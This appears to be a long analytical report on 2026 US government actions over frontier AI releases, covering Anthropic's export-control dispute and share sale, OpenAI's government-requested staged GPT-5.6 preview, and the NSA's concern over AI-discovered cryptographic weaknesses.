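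Commercial rivalry is the least convincing explanation, because Amazon had far more to lose than its Nova models, which compete with Claude, were likely to gain. At the November share price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $16 billion on paper. Still, Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies may use what they learn about its operations to help their competing products, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Amazon could also have had a less hostile commercial motive, such as staying on good terms with a government that buys its cloud services. That would fit the known facts as well as a sense of duty does.

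On this evidence, Amazon most likely passed on a real concern to officials who were already alert to such concerns, without intending to get the model shut down. Emails between Amazon and the government from before 11 June would show whether officials had asked for the tests.

Amazon stepped back once the government and Anthropic began negotiating. It later worked with Anthropic and others on the draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, the subject that had divided the two companies.

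### Investors and partners in the two disputes

The Pentagon dispute threatened Anthropic's partners more directly than the June order did. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic could have forced each of them to give up either its Pentagon work or one of the fastest-growing products on its cloud.

Some investors reportedly contacted the administration privately in early March, while officials and Anthropic were still exchanging contract language. A public protest could have made them Hegseth's next target, but in private they could tell officials what the ban would cost other American companies, a point Anthropic was badly placed to make for itself. There is no sign that they changed Hegseth's mind. He formally designated the company anyway, and a court later stopped the ban on contractors.

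Anthropic also gave its partners a reason to keep selling Claude. On 5 March Amodei published a conciliatory statement that said the designation was narrow and need not affect the vast majority of customers. The statement appears in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, an issue of the newsletter Mowshowitz writes as thezvi. Four days later Anthropic told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions. The two statements are consistent if Amodei meant the statute and the company's lawyers meant Hegseth's broader ban, but a nervous customer might have noticed the difference.

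Google had invested in Anthropic and rented it chips, but it was also one of the companies the Pentagon wanted as a replacement. If Google lost revenue from Claude, it could hope to recover some of that money through its own military contracts, which made it a less dependable ally than an investor with no AI models to sell.

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia gave a clearer sign of their views in November, when they bought Anthropic shares at the same price as the public. The private sale was worth about $26 billion and also included the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. According to Technopolis News, Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, which leaves about $6 billion for Microsoft and the other four. By then the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's designation, and the government had shut down two of Anthropic's models in a day.

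The purchases show that these companies did not think another order would ruin Anthropic. But ordinary investors have some reason to be cautious about this evidence, because the buyers also supply Anthropic with chips and cloud computing. Anthropic spends much of its money on these, so some of what its partners invest will come back to them as sales.

Partners can also increase a developer's financial losses from government action. According to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a government order pushed Anthropic's revenue below those targets, the company could lose investment as well as customers.

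### The share sale as pressure

In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, exceeding OpenAI's valuation for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's finances before the public sees them. The filing gave Anthropic the option of selling shares without committing it to a date or price.

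The Commerce Department's order arrived eleven days later. Anthropic's leaders now had to think about both officials, who wanted concessions, and future shareholders, who wanted to know whether the government could take the company's best product off the market.

A 1% fall in Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would be $9.65 billion, about 48 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract that began the year's disputes. A company preparing to sell shares also has to tell buyers about serious risks, and an unresolved order against its newest models would certainly have counted as one. Anthropic could have accepted expensive safety commitments in June and still gained financially if they reassured investors.

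Some investors may have already accounted for the risk of government intervention. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that week, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," and argued that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen intervention coming. If most investors agreed with him, the order would have lowered Anthropic's value less than one might expect from such a dramatic step.

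Anthropic also did not need the money immediately. It had just raised $65 billion, and by the autumn it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could have postponed the share sale for months without running short of cash. It does need outside capital in the longer run, because it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's figures. The pressure in June came more from the risk of a lower share price, a damaged reputation and a rival preparing its own share sale than from an urgent need for cash.

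Anthropic went ahead with the sale. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed. It raised about $93.5 billion before fees, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The private sale to partners brought the total to $119.5 billion. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, about 55% more than in May.

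Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an "existential threat" to the company in June. The November price makes that look exaggerated, but investors set it almost five months after Lutnick lifted the restrictions, so we can't infer from it what they would have paid if Fable 5 had still been offline. When Anthropic negotiated, it had to worry that Fable 5 would stay offline.

### What Anthropic told investors about the government

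Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages describing risks to the business, out of roughly 300.

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes an earlier version, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic listed Trump's order to federal agencies, the Pentagon's designation and the June export restrictions, and warned that similar actions could follow. It said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the Pentagon dispute. In the public version, it added that customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such protection would be expensive if many customers demanded it, because Anthropic would have to compensate them for shutdowns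 it could not prevent.

Anthropic was franker about politics in its IPO filing than it had been in its dealings with officials. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning that its public positions have attracted "criticism from influential political figures". The company told investors that it might face investigations, worse treatment in government contracts, or enforcement that rivals in a similar position would not face. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) adds that the company also listed licensing restrictions and action against employees' visas. Anthropic had 219 skilled-worker visa beneficiaries approved between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, so a visa dispute could slow its research even without an order about its models.

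In June, Anthropic called the export order a misunderstanding and thanked the administration for its partnership. It needed officials to reverse the decision, and accusing them of bias would not have helped. Four months later, it warned investors that government bodies might single it out, because it needed to protect itself from shareholders who might later sue over risks it had not disclosed.

That legal incentive also limits what readers can infer from the warnings. Companies routinely list every risk their lawyers can identify, and Anthropic's list includes catastrophic risks to humanity. The warnings are good evidence of which government powers the company takes seriously, but not of how likely officials are to use them.

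Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Shareholders who bought in November therefore cannot easily complain that they weren't told. This gives the company some freedom to risk another confrontation, and its founders' control of most votes adds to that freedom.

The partnerships also give the government leverage. Anthropic warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny, and it disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. Lina Khan, who opened an earlier inquiry into such deals when she chaired the commission, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. An official who wanted to pressure Anthropic could therefore target its partners' investments, and those partners have many other interests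 to protect in Washington.

### Lost and gained business

In March, Anthropic forecast in court billions of dollars in damage from the government's measures. Its later figures suggest the damage was much smaller, though they don't rule out some damage.

In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune reported. Anthropic lost customers and influence, but only a modest amount of revenue, because the contract was small. Nobody has published a full list of the other customers that left.

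Anthropic's total revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz, who regards this as a slowdown by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, a run of less popular models, seasonal effects and Fable 5's rules on keeping customers' data. He does not list the June order as a cause. But Anthropic had adopted the data rules to help it investigate attacks, so concern about misuse may have reduced its sales even after the government withdrew.

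The same figures give a rough upper limit on the sales Anthropic lost during the June shutdown. A 45% rise to $16.8 billion implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If Anthropic had sold nothing for eighteen days, it would have lost about $2.3 billion. The real figure must be far lower, because only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, and Anthropic had told customers on the first evening that its other models would keep working. This estimate leaves out customers who later decided to rely on another developer.

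Ramp, which provides company credit cards and expense-management software, tracks which AI products its business customers pay for. Its data show that business adoption of Anthropic rose after the Pentagon's designation, which is good evidence that businesses did not abandon Claude in large numbers.

But adoption figures count customers, so a small firm that subscribes can offset a large contractor that cancels a subscription worth millions. Ramp's customers also do not represent the whole economy, and companies that sell to the military had the most reason to leave. Businesses that buy Claude through Amazon or another cloud provider may appear in spending records as that provider's customers, and such sales provide almost half of Anthropic's revenue. The data are therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim that the designation harmed its government business and its sales to contractors.

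The designation also doesn't seem to have worried traders. *Having Your Own Government Try To Destroy You* argued that the designation was good for business, at least temporarily, based on the price of a complicated contract meant to track Anthropic's value. The publicity could plausibly have helped, since the dispute introduced Claude to many people who approved of Anthropic's position. However, the contract's price reflected traders' expectations, not customers' purchases, and it could have risen for unrelated reasons.

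Anthropic also earned its third-quarter revenue while Lin's injunction protected it and after Lutnick had lifted the export order. The growth is therefore weak evidence of what the contractor ban or the export order would have cost the company if either had stayed in force.

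## GPT-5.6: a staged release at the government's request, June 2026

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, but the government never issued a legal order. The Information reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 24 June that the model would go to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked for this. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June and released the models to the public on 9 July.

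### The request

The request came from the National Cyber Director's staff and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, they wanted OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners while the administration built its framework for testing new models. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

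An unnamed source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Amazon had reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, but nobody is known to have reported one for GPT-5.6. Officials had already seen a preview of the model's abilities, and the source said OpenAI had been working with them on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown.

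Howard Lutnick, who had just signed the order closing two of Anthropic's models to foreigners, spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6 on 24 June. Axios's source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, summarising The Information, says he called to warn Altman against a public release without the agencies' approval. Both accounts may describe the same call, since even a polite remark about approval could have sounded like a warning so soon after the Anthropic order.

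It was unclear which officials OpenAI had to satisfy. Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, describes confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge, because the White House had approached OpenAI while the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic. Officials were also competing with each other. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. Altman ended up dealing with both men and Lutnick.

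### How customers got access

OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback on it, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House approved customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The government approved roughly 20 customers for the start of the preview, and OpenAI did not name them. The number of customers OpenAI proposed is also unknown, so the government could have approved all of them or only a small fraction.

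OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some outside the United States. On 7 July it announced the public launch date and said it was expanding the preview globally, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The restricted period lasted 13 days.

The limits applied to all three GPT-5.6 models, although OpenAI described the mid-priced Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which it was already selling. Concern about Mythos-like capability is therefore a weak reason to hold back Terra, though OpenAI reported that all three models had improved strongly on a test of exploiting software flaws. It is unclear whether officials asked for limits on the cheaper models or OpenAI preferred to launch all three together.

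Some outside testers apparently lost access to GPT-5.6 after they had started using it. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not say why he lost access, but the restriction is a likely reason.

OpenAI and the White House disagree about how the restriction ended. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. A White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The law did not require permission, but OpenAI kept the models from the public until CAISI had tested them and officials had finished their discussions with the company.

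### What Altman told staff and what OpenAI told the public

In a memo on 25 June, Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement the next day, OpenAI wrote only that it had chosen "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Someone who read only the announcement could conclude that OpenAI picked the customers and informed officials afterwards. OpenAI executives corrected that impression when they briefed reporters the same day, but OpenAI left the softer wording in the announcement.

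OpenAI otherwise told the two audiences much the same thing. Altman told staff, and OpenAI told the public, that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released soon. Altman wrote in the memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI objected more pointedly in public, writing that such a process should not become the default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners. Altman told employees he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI told the public "in the coming weeks".

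OpenAI also reported in the announcement that, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety policy. It also said such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

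OpenAI gave the public two reasons for the limited preview: the government's request and its own caution. The second reason is in tension with its complaint that limited access hurts defenders. OpenAI could have meant both if it wanted a gradual release but preferred to choose the customers itself. Citing its own caution also made the decision look less like giving in to the government.

Altman was much warmer once the models were out. On CNBC on 9 July he described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He said OpenAI had made "many changes" but did not say what they were. He also said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The process had been fairly quick, but outsiders could not judge whether it was fair, because neither side had published the criteria for approving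 customers or the problems that testers found.

By September the administration had also reviewed OpenAI's next major model, Astra. Altman told Axios that this review was voluntary, but "we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He may still have objected, as he did in June, to officials controlling who could use a finished model, but he is not known to have opposed testing.

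### Why a request was enough

Cybersecurity Dive asked OpenAI why it had complied with a request that was not legally binding, and the company did not answer. OpenAI's public explanation, that a limited preview was the "strongest path" to a wide release, is consistent with what Altman told staff. But OpenAI did not say what it expected to happen if it launched to everyone on 26 June instead.

OpenAI may have cooperated because it feared an order like Anthropic's. The timing and Lutnick's reported warning support this explanation. Officials' disputed account of the Anthropic case, repeated in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, would have added to the fear. Whether or not the account is accurate, other developers could conclude from it that declining a request may lead to an order. But OpenAI was reportedly discussing the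 release with officials before the Anthropic order, so fear of that order cannot explain all of its cooperation.

There is also direct evidence that OpenAI partly agreed with officials about the risk. CNN's source said the company and the administration both regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that it was uncertain how people might misuse Sol. But a person familiar with the company's thinking told WIRED that OpenAI was "not happy" about the delay. OpenAI probably agreed that the model needed care, but not that officials should approve each customer.

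OpenAI's good relations with the administration explain why the government asked politely better than they explain why OpenAI agreed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman had visited the White House on 3 June and written that Trump's new executive order "gets the balance right". Axios, by contrast, mentioned reports that personality clashes had contributed to the order against Anthropic. OpenAI and the administration were also discussing whether the government should own part of the company. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said that reports of a proposed 5% stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies" but confirmed that talks were continuing. Those talks gave OpenAI another reason to avoid a quarrel, though no source links them to its decision on GPT-5.6.

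Of the possible motives, a planned share sale has the weakest support. OpenAI was considering delaying the sale at the time, which Semafor mentioned alongside the government's request with the words "perhaps coincidentally". The New York Times, which Semafor cites, attributed OpenAI's hesitation to SpaceX's volatile first days on the stock market and to unsettled share prices generally. When CNBC asked whether OpenAI would go public this year, Altman answered, "I don't know." If OpenAI might postpone the sale anyway, it had less reason to make concessions to help it go ahead.

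OpenAI most likely accepted a short delay because it shared some of the officials' concern and expected refusing to hurt it more than the delay would. The public evidence does not show which reason mattered more. Altman's complete memo, or notes of his conversation with Lutnick, would help answer that.

### Trump's technology allies disagree

In late June David Sacks warned on X that the administration was abandoning the approach Trump had set out a year earlier, of winning the AI race by being "pro-innovation". "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Two weeks earlier he had defended the order against Anthropic. He seems to have reconciled the two positions by blaming Dario Amodei for the government's alarm. On a podcast he said that Amodei had come to Washington in April, told officials he had built a cyberweapon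 and "spiked the cortisol level". Sacks conceded that "there was some truth to it", according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), which reprints an Associated Press report.

Investors and executives had more practical complaints. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that AI had improved quickly because laboratories kept overtaking one another, a race that government delays could slow. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" because investors might pay less for a laboratory if officials could delay its best products. Unlike Sacks, some of these critics wanted clearer rules rather than fewer restrictions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan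 Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought government involvement was "super important" as long as officials balanced safety against broad access.

Democrats also objected to the lack of rules. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Fortune (2026) reported that in August five Democratic senators cited both the Anthropic order and the OpenAI request as examples of an "unpredictable approach".

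The White House is not known to have answered Sacks directly. An official told CNN that the White House continued "to collaborate with frontier AI labs to develop shared approaches." That statement did not address the complaint about unclear rules. Axios's source on the request denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand and said, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

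That claim does not fit another OpenAI release from the same week. On 22 June the company updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, without any known objection from officials. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Officials may have been less concerned because OpenAI aimed the update at security companies and researchers. If so, they cared about who would use a model as well as how capable it was.

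Sacks repeated his warning on 17 July, the day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. That model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. Sacks wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" in a complaint about a push for federal agencies to approve models in advance, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Kimi K3 is good evidence that the race is close, but not that the June restrictions made the United States lose its lead, because a 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 could hardly have improved a Chinese model's coding.

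Two security evaluations that Axios mentioned in June give Sacks's side a stronger argument. They found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If attackers can get similar help from a Chinese model, holding back an American one offers less protection. The delay could still give defenders some time, provided they are among the approved customers.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's treatment compared

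| Measure | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Export-control order with criminal and civil penalties | Request with no stated penalty |
| Notice | 90 minutes by phone, according to an Anthropic source; officials say they had asked for hours | At least two days before the preview; talks reportedly began before 12 June |
| Reasons supplied | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; a jailbreak, described orally | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
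| Length | Mythos 5 partly back after 14 days; controls on both lifted after 18 | 13 days from preview to public release |
| Conditions accepted | New classifier; commitments covering future models | Government-approved customers and further testing; "many changes", not disclosed |
| Public tone | Disputed the facts and called the order a misunderstanding | Accepted the limits but objected to them as a lasting process |

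OpenAI clearly got better notice than Anthropic, and it never faced a threat of prosecution. It is harder to say which company got the better explanation. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named a risk but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. OpenAI may have learned more in its private talks, but the government did not publish any evidence about GPT-5.6 either.

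The restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic differed less than the way the government imposed them. On the evening of 26 June, both companies could offer their strongest new model only to customers on a government-approved list. Despite its friendlier approach, OpenAI had about 20 such customers for GPT-5.6, while Anthropic had more than 100 for Mythos 5.

The comparison is also unfair to Anthropic because Fable 5 was already public. Officials who believed its safeguards had failed would have worried that someone could misuse it while the talks went on. They could discuss GPT-5.6 for weeks without that worry. Delaying GPT-5.6 also did little harm to OpenAI's customers, since few of them had started using it, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that businesses already relied on. Even if the two companies had been equally cooperative, officials would have had reason to act faster against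 Fable 5, and Anthropic would have had more reason to resist.

Anthropic had cooperated before its launch too, by letting government testers examine Fable 5. OpenAI also had the advantage of going second. It had seen what happened to Anthropic, and officials had just spent two weeks dealing with the consequences of a sudden shutdown.

The two cases differ in too many ways to establish that cooperation earns a developer better treatment, and OpenAI faced restrictions even though it cooperated. A better test would be a case in which a developer on good terms with the White House declined a request about an unreleased model, which OpenAI could have done in June but did not.

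## The NSA's request about cryptography research, late 2026

In June the government limited who could use finished models. By autumn, according to press reports, the NSA was asking developers to stop a line of cryptography research. AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

Encryption keeps bank logins, private messages and military networks secret by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A flaw in the mathematics is harder to repair than an ordinary software bug, because every product that uses the flawed method has to switch to another. The NSA both protects secrets and breaks codes, so it has two reasons to care about such flaws. The NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so a future attack could expose messages people send today.

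*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Security experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the findings only weaken some older methods or defeat them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

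### From private disclosures to a public warning

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress | Press reports; Anthropic and OpenAI later confirm that they reported weaknesses |
| October and November | Anthropic's cryptography research stalls, then Google's | Press reports |
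| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused too | Press report |
| 2 December | The NSA issues a public warning, and eight technology companies support it | Public statements |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for the pauses | Press report |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement, which the White House shares | Public statements |
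| 6 December | Axios and Reuters describe the NSA's wider role and its plans for new rules | Press reports |
| 8 December | The NSA replies that it is not slowing AI | Public reply |

The New York Times' sources said the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and leave anything further to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The request for a dedicated team suggests that the NSA wanted some of the research to continue, but with fewer people and with NSA oversight.

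Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), but VandeHei thought it unclear whether all three had.

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Yet on 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Anthropic may have finished that work before October, or the NSA may have asked it to stop research only on older methods. If neither is true, the pause was looser than the source suggested.

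Two days later the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It cited the companies' disclosures and described a "significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that in a second statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and so even a distant threat can require an early start. But the officials did not name the affected methods, and many people assumed the worst. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

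*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call the same day. VandeHei wrote that the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected, and that they welcomed the accompanying guidance.

### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their five-paragraph statement on a Saturday, after days of speculation about who had found what. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) criticizes the companies for explaining who had found something while saying almost nothing about what it was.

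The companies conceded that researchers at each of them had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the mathematics and had "always existed". The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, which suggests they took the danger seriously even though they called it remote.

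They did not say which methods were affected, how badly, or whether the NSA had asked them to stop, and they did not mention Google. They announced no pause and defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities as "best practice", since people trust an encryption method only after experts have repeatedly failed to break it.

One promise comes close to a pause, however. The companies said they were tightening safeguards so that neither the models they sell nor those they use internally would assist anyone in devising new ways to break common encryption methods. If those safeguards also apply to the companies' own researchers, who use the internal models, then the companies have agreed to much of what the NSA reportedly wanted without calling it a pause.

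The companies may not have been free to discuss the request. They acknowledged "close consultation" with the government on "what to disclose and when", and officials could have objected to any mention of the request. The companies also said they had stressed the need to move "responsibly and quickly", which reads like a mild complaint about delay.

The White House shared the statement on X alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". The White House was promoting a statement in which two developers argued against slowing research, two days after the press reported that the NSA wanted a pause. Officials may have cared more about calming the public than about that argument, or they may have disagreed among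 themselves.

Altman was more accommodating than the joint statement. On a podcast released the next day, he called encryption a "special case" and said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and "who sees what when". In June, he had objected to officials approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one. The two positions are consistent if he thinks officials should control a dangerous discovery but not ordinary access to a product.

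The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions for its 6 December report. Two days later, the agency pushed back against the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The NSA could still have asked for a pause, since it may not consider stopping work in one field to be slowing AI as a whole.

### Knowledge as leverage

The NSA needed the companies' reports, whereas in the earlier disputes officials could withhold something the companies needed, such as a contract or permission to serve foreigners. Without the reports, the agency might not have known which systems to repair first, and it still needs the companies to report whatever their next models find. Punishing a developer for a disclosure would give every developer a reason to keep quiet. The agency depended on Anthropic to learn about flaws in encryption even after the Pentagon, which the NSA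 is part of, had excluded the company as a supply-chain risk.

This leverage is limited, though. Once a company has disclosed a finding to the government, it can offer only further help and future discoveries. It could not credibly threaten to publish a finding, because an attack would endanger its own systems and customers too. It also cannot defend itself with evidence that it has promised to keep secret, whereas Anthropic could publish a comparison with other models in the argument over the Fable 5 jailbreak.

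Dangerous knowledge also gives the state a strong reason to take control. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering three rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit how far commercial users could use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at any significant findings.

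The third rule would weaken the companies most, because if they had to report every important discovery, they could no longer offer disclosure as a favour. Clearances would cause a problem already seen with the June export order, because developers employ many foreign researchers. One source told Reuters that some of these researchers feared the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it.

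The NSA had shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether it meant them as formal requirements or who would enforce them. Such rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs. The Commerce Department, which issued the June export order, has traditionally policed exports of cryptography.

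### Why two rivals spoke together

Neither company has explained why it chose a joint statement, but both had reasons to avoid speaking alone. Rumours were already spreading that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. If Anthropic had replied by itself, readers might have taken the reply as a boast or an admission, and many would have asked what OpenAI knew. A joint statement could show that the discoveries did not come from one reckless laboratory, and it would make it harder for the government to single out either company.

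A shared position also protects the two companies from each other, because pausing alone risks falling behind a rival and carrying on alone risks looking irresponsible. They had also cooperated on security before. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August they joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

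The word "separately" also helps their case. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could too, perhaps in another country. The argument would be stronger if both had found the same weaknesses, but they did not say that they had.

Google's absence is harder to explain. The company had reportedly disclosed less to the government, so it may have had less to announce. It had also reportedly halted its cryptography research and may not have wanted to discuss that.

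### Has the government quietly rejected other models?

In the same article, VandeHei made the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

The evidence for close NSA scrutiny is fairly good. Trump's June order lets the agency's director decide which models the order covers, and the agency reportedly had to agree before Fable 5 could return. The evidence that officials rejected "several models" is much weaker. VandeHei named no source, model, company or date, and he did not explain how officials rejected anything. He may have been counting Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public, in which case his claim adds nothing new.

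If he meant other models, his claim contradicts the White House's position that companies decide when to release a model. The claim is still plausible, because the testing framework had not been published and a developer on good terms with officials has little reason to reveal that they rejected its model. The question would be settled if someone named a rejected model and its developer confirmed the rejection.

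### Should the research slow down?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued against slowing the research. She supported careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her point that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a pause would mostly deprive defenders of an early warning.

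Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and other independent experts agreed that controls would damage national security.

The timing also favours more research. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green (quoted in Willison, 2026) welcomed AI's growing ability to attack encryption because the world was already choosing and adopting new methods. Engineers can drop a flawed method more easily before it is widely installed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) had just provided an example, describing two new attacks, one of them on a method designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both.

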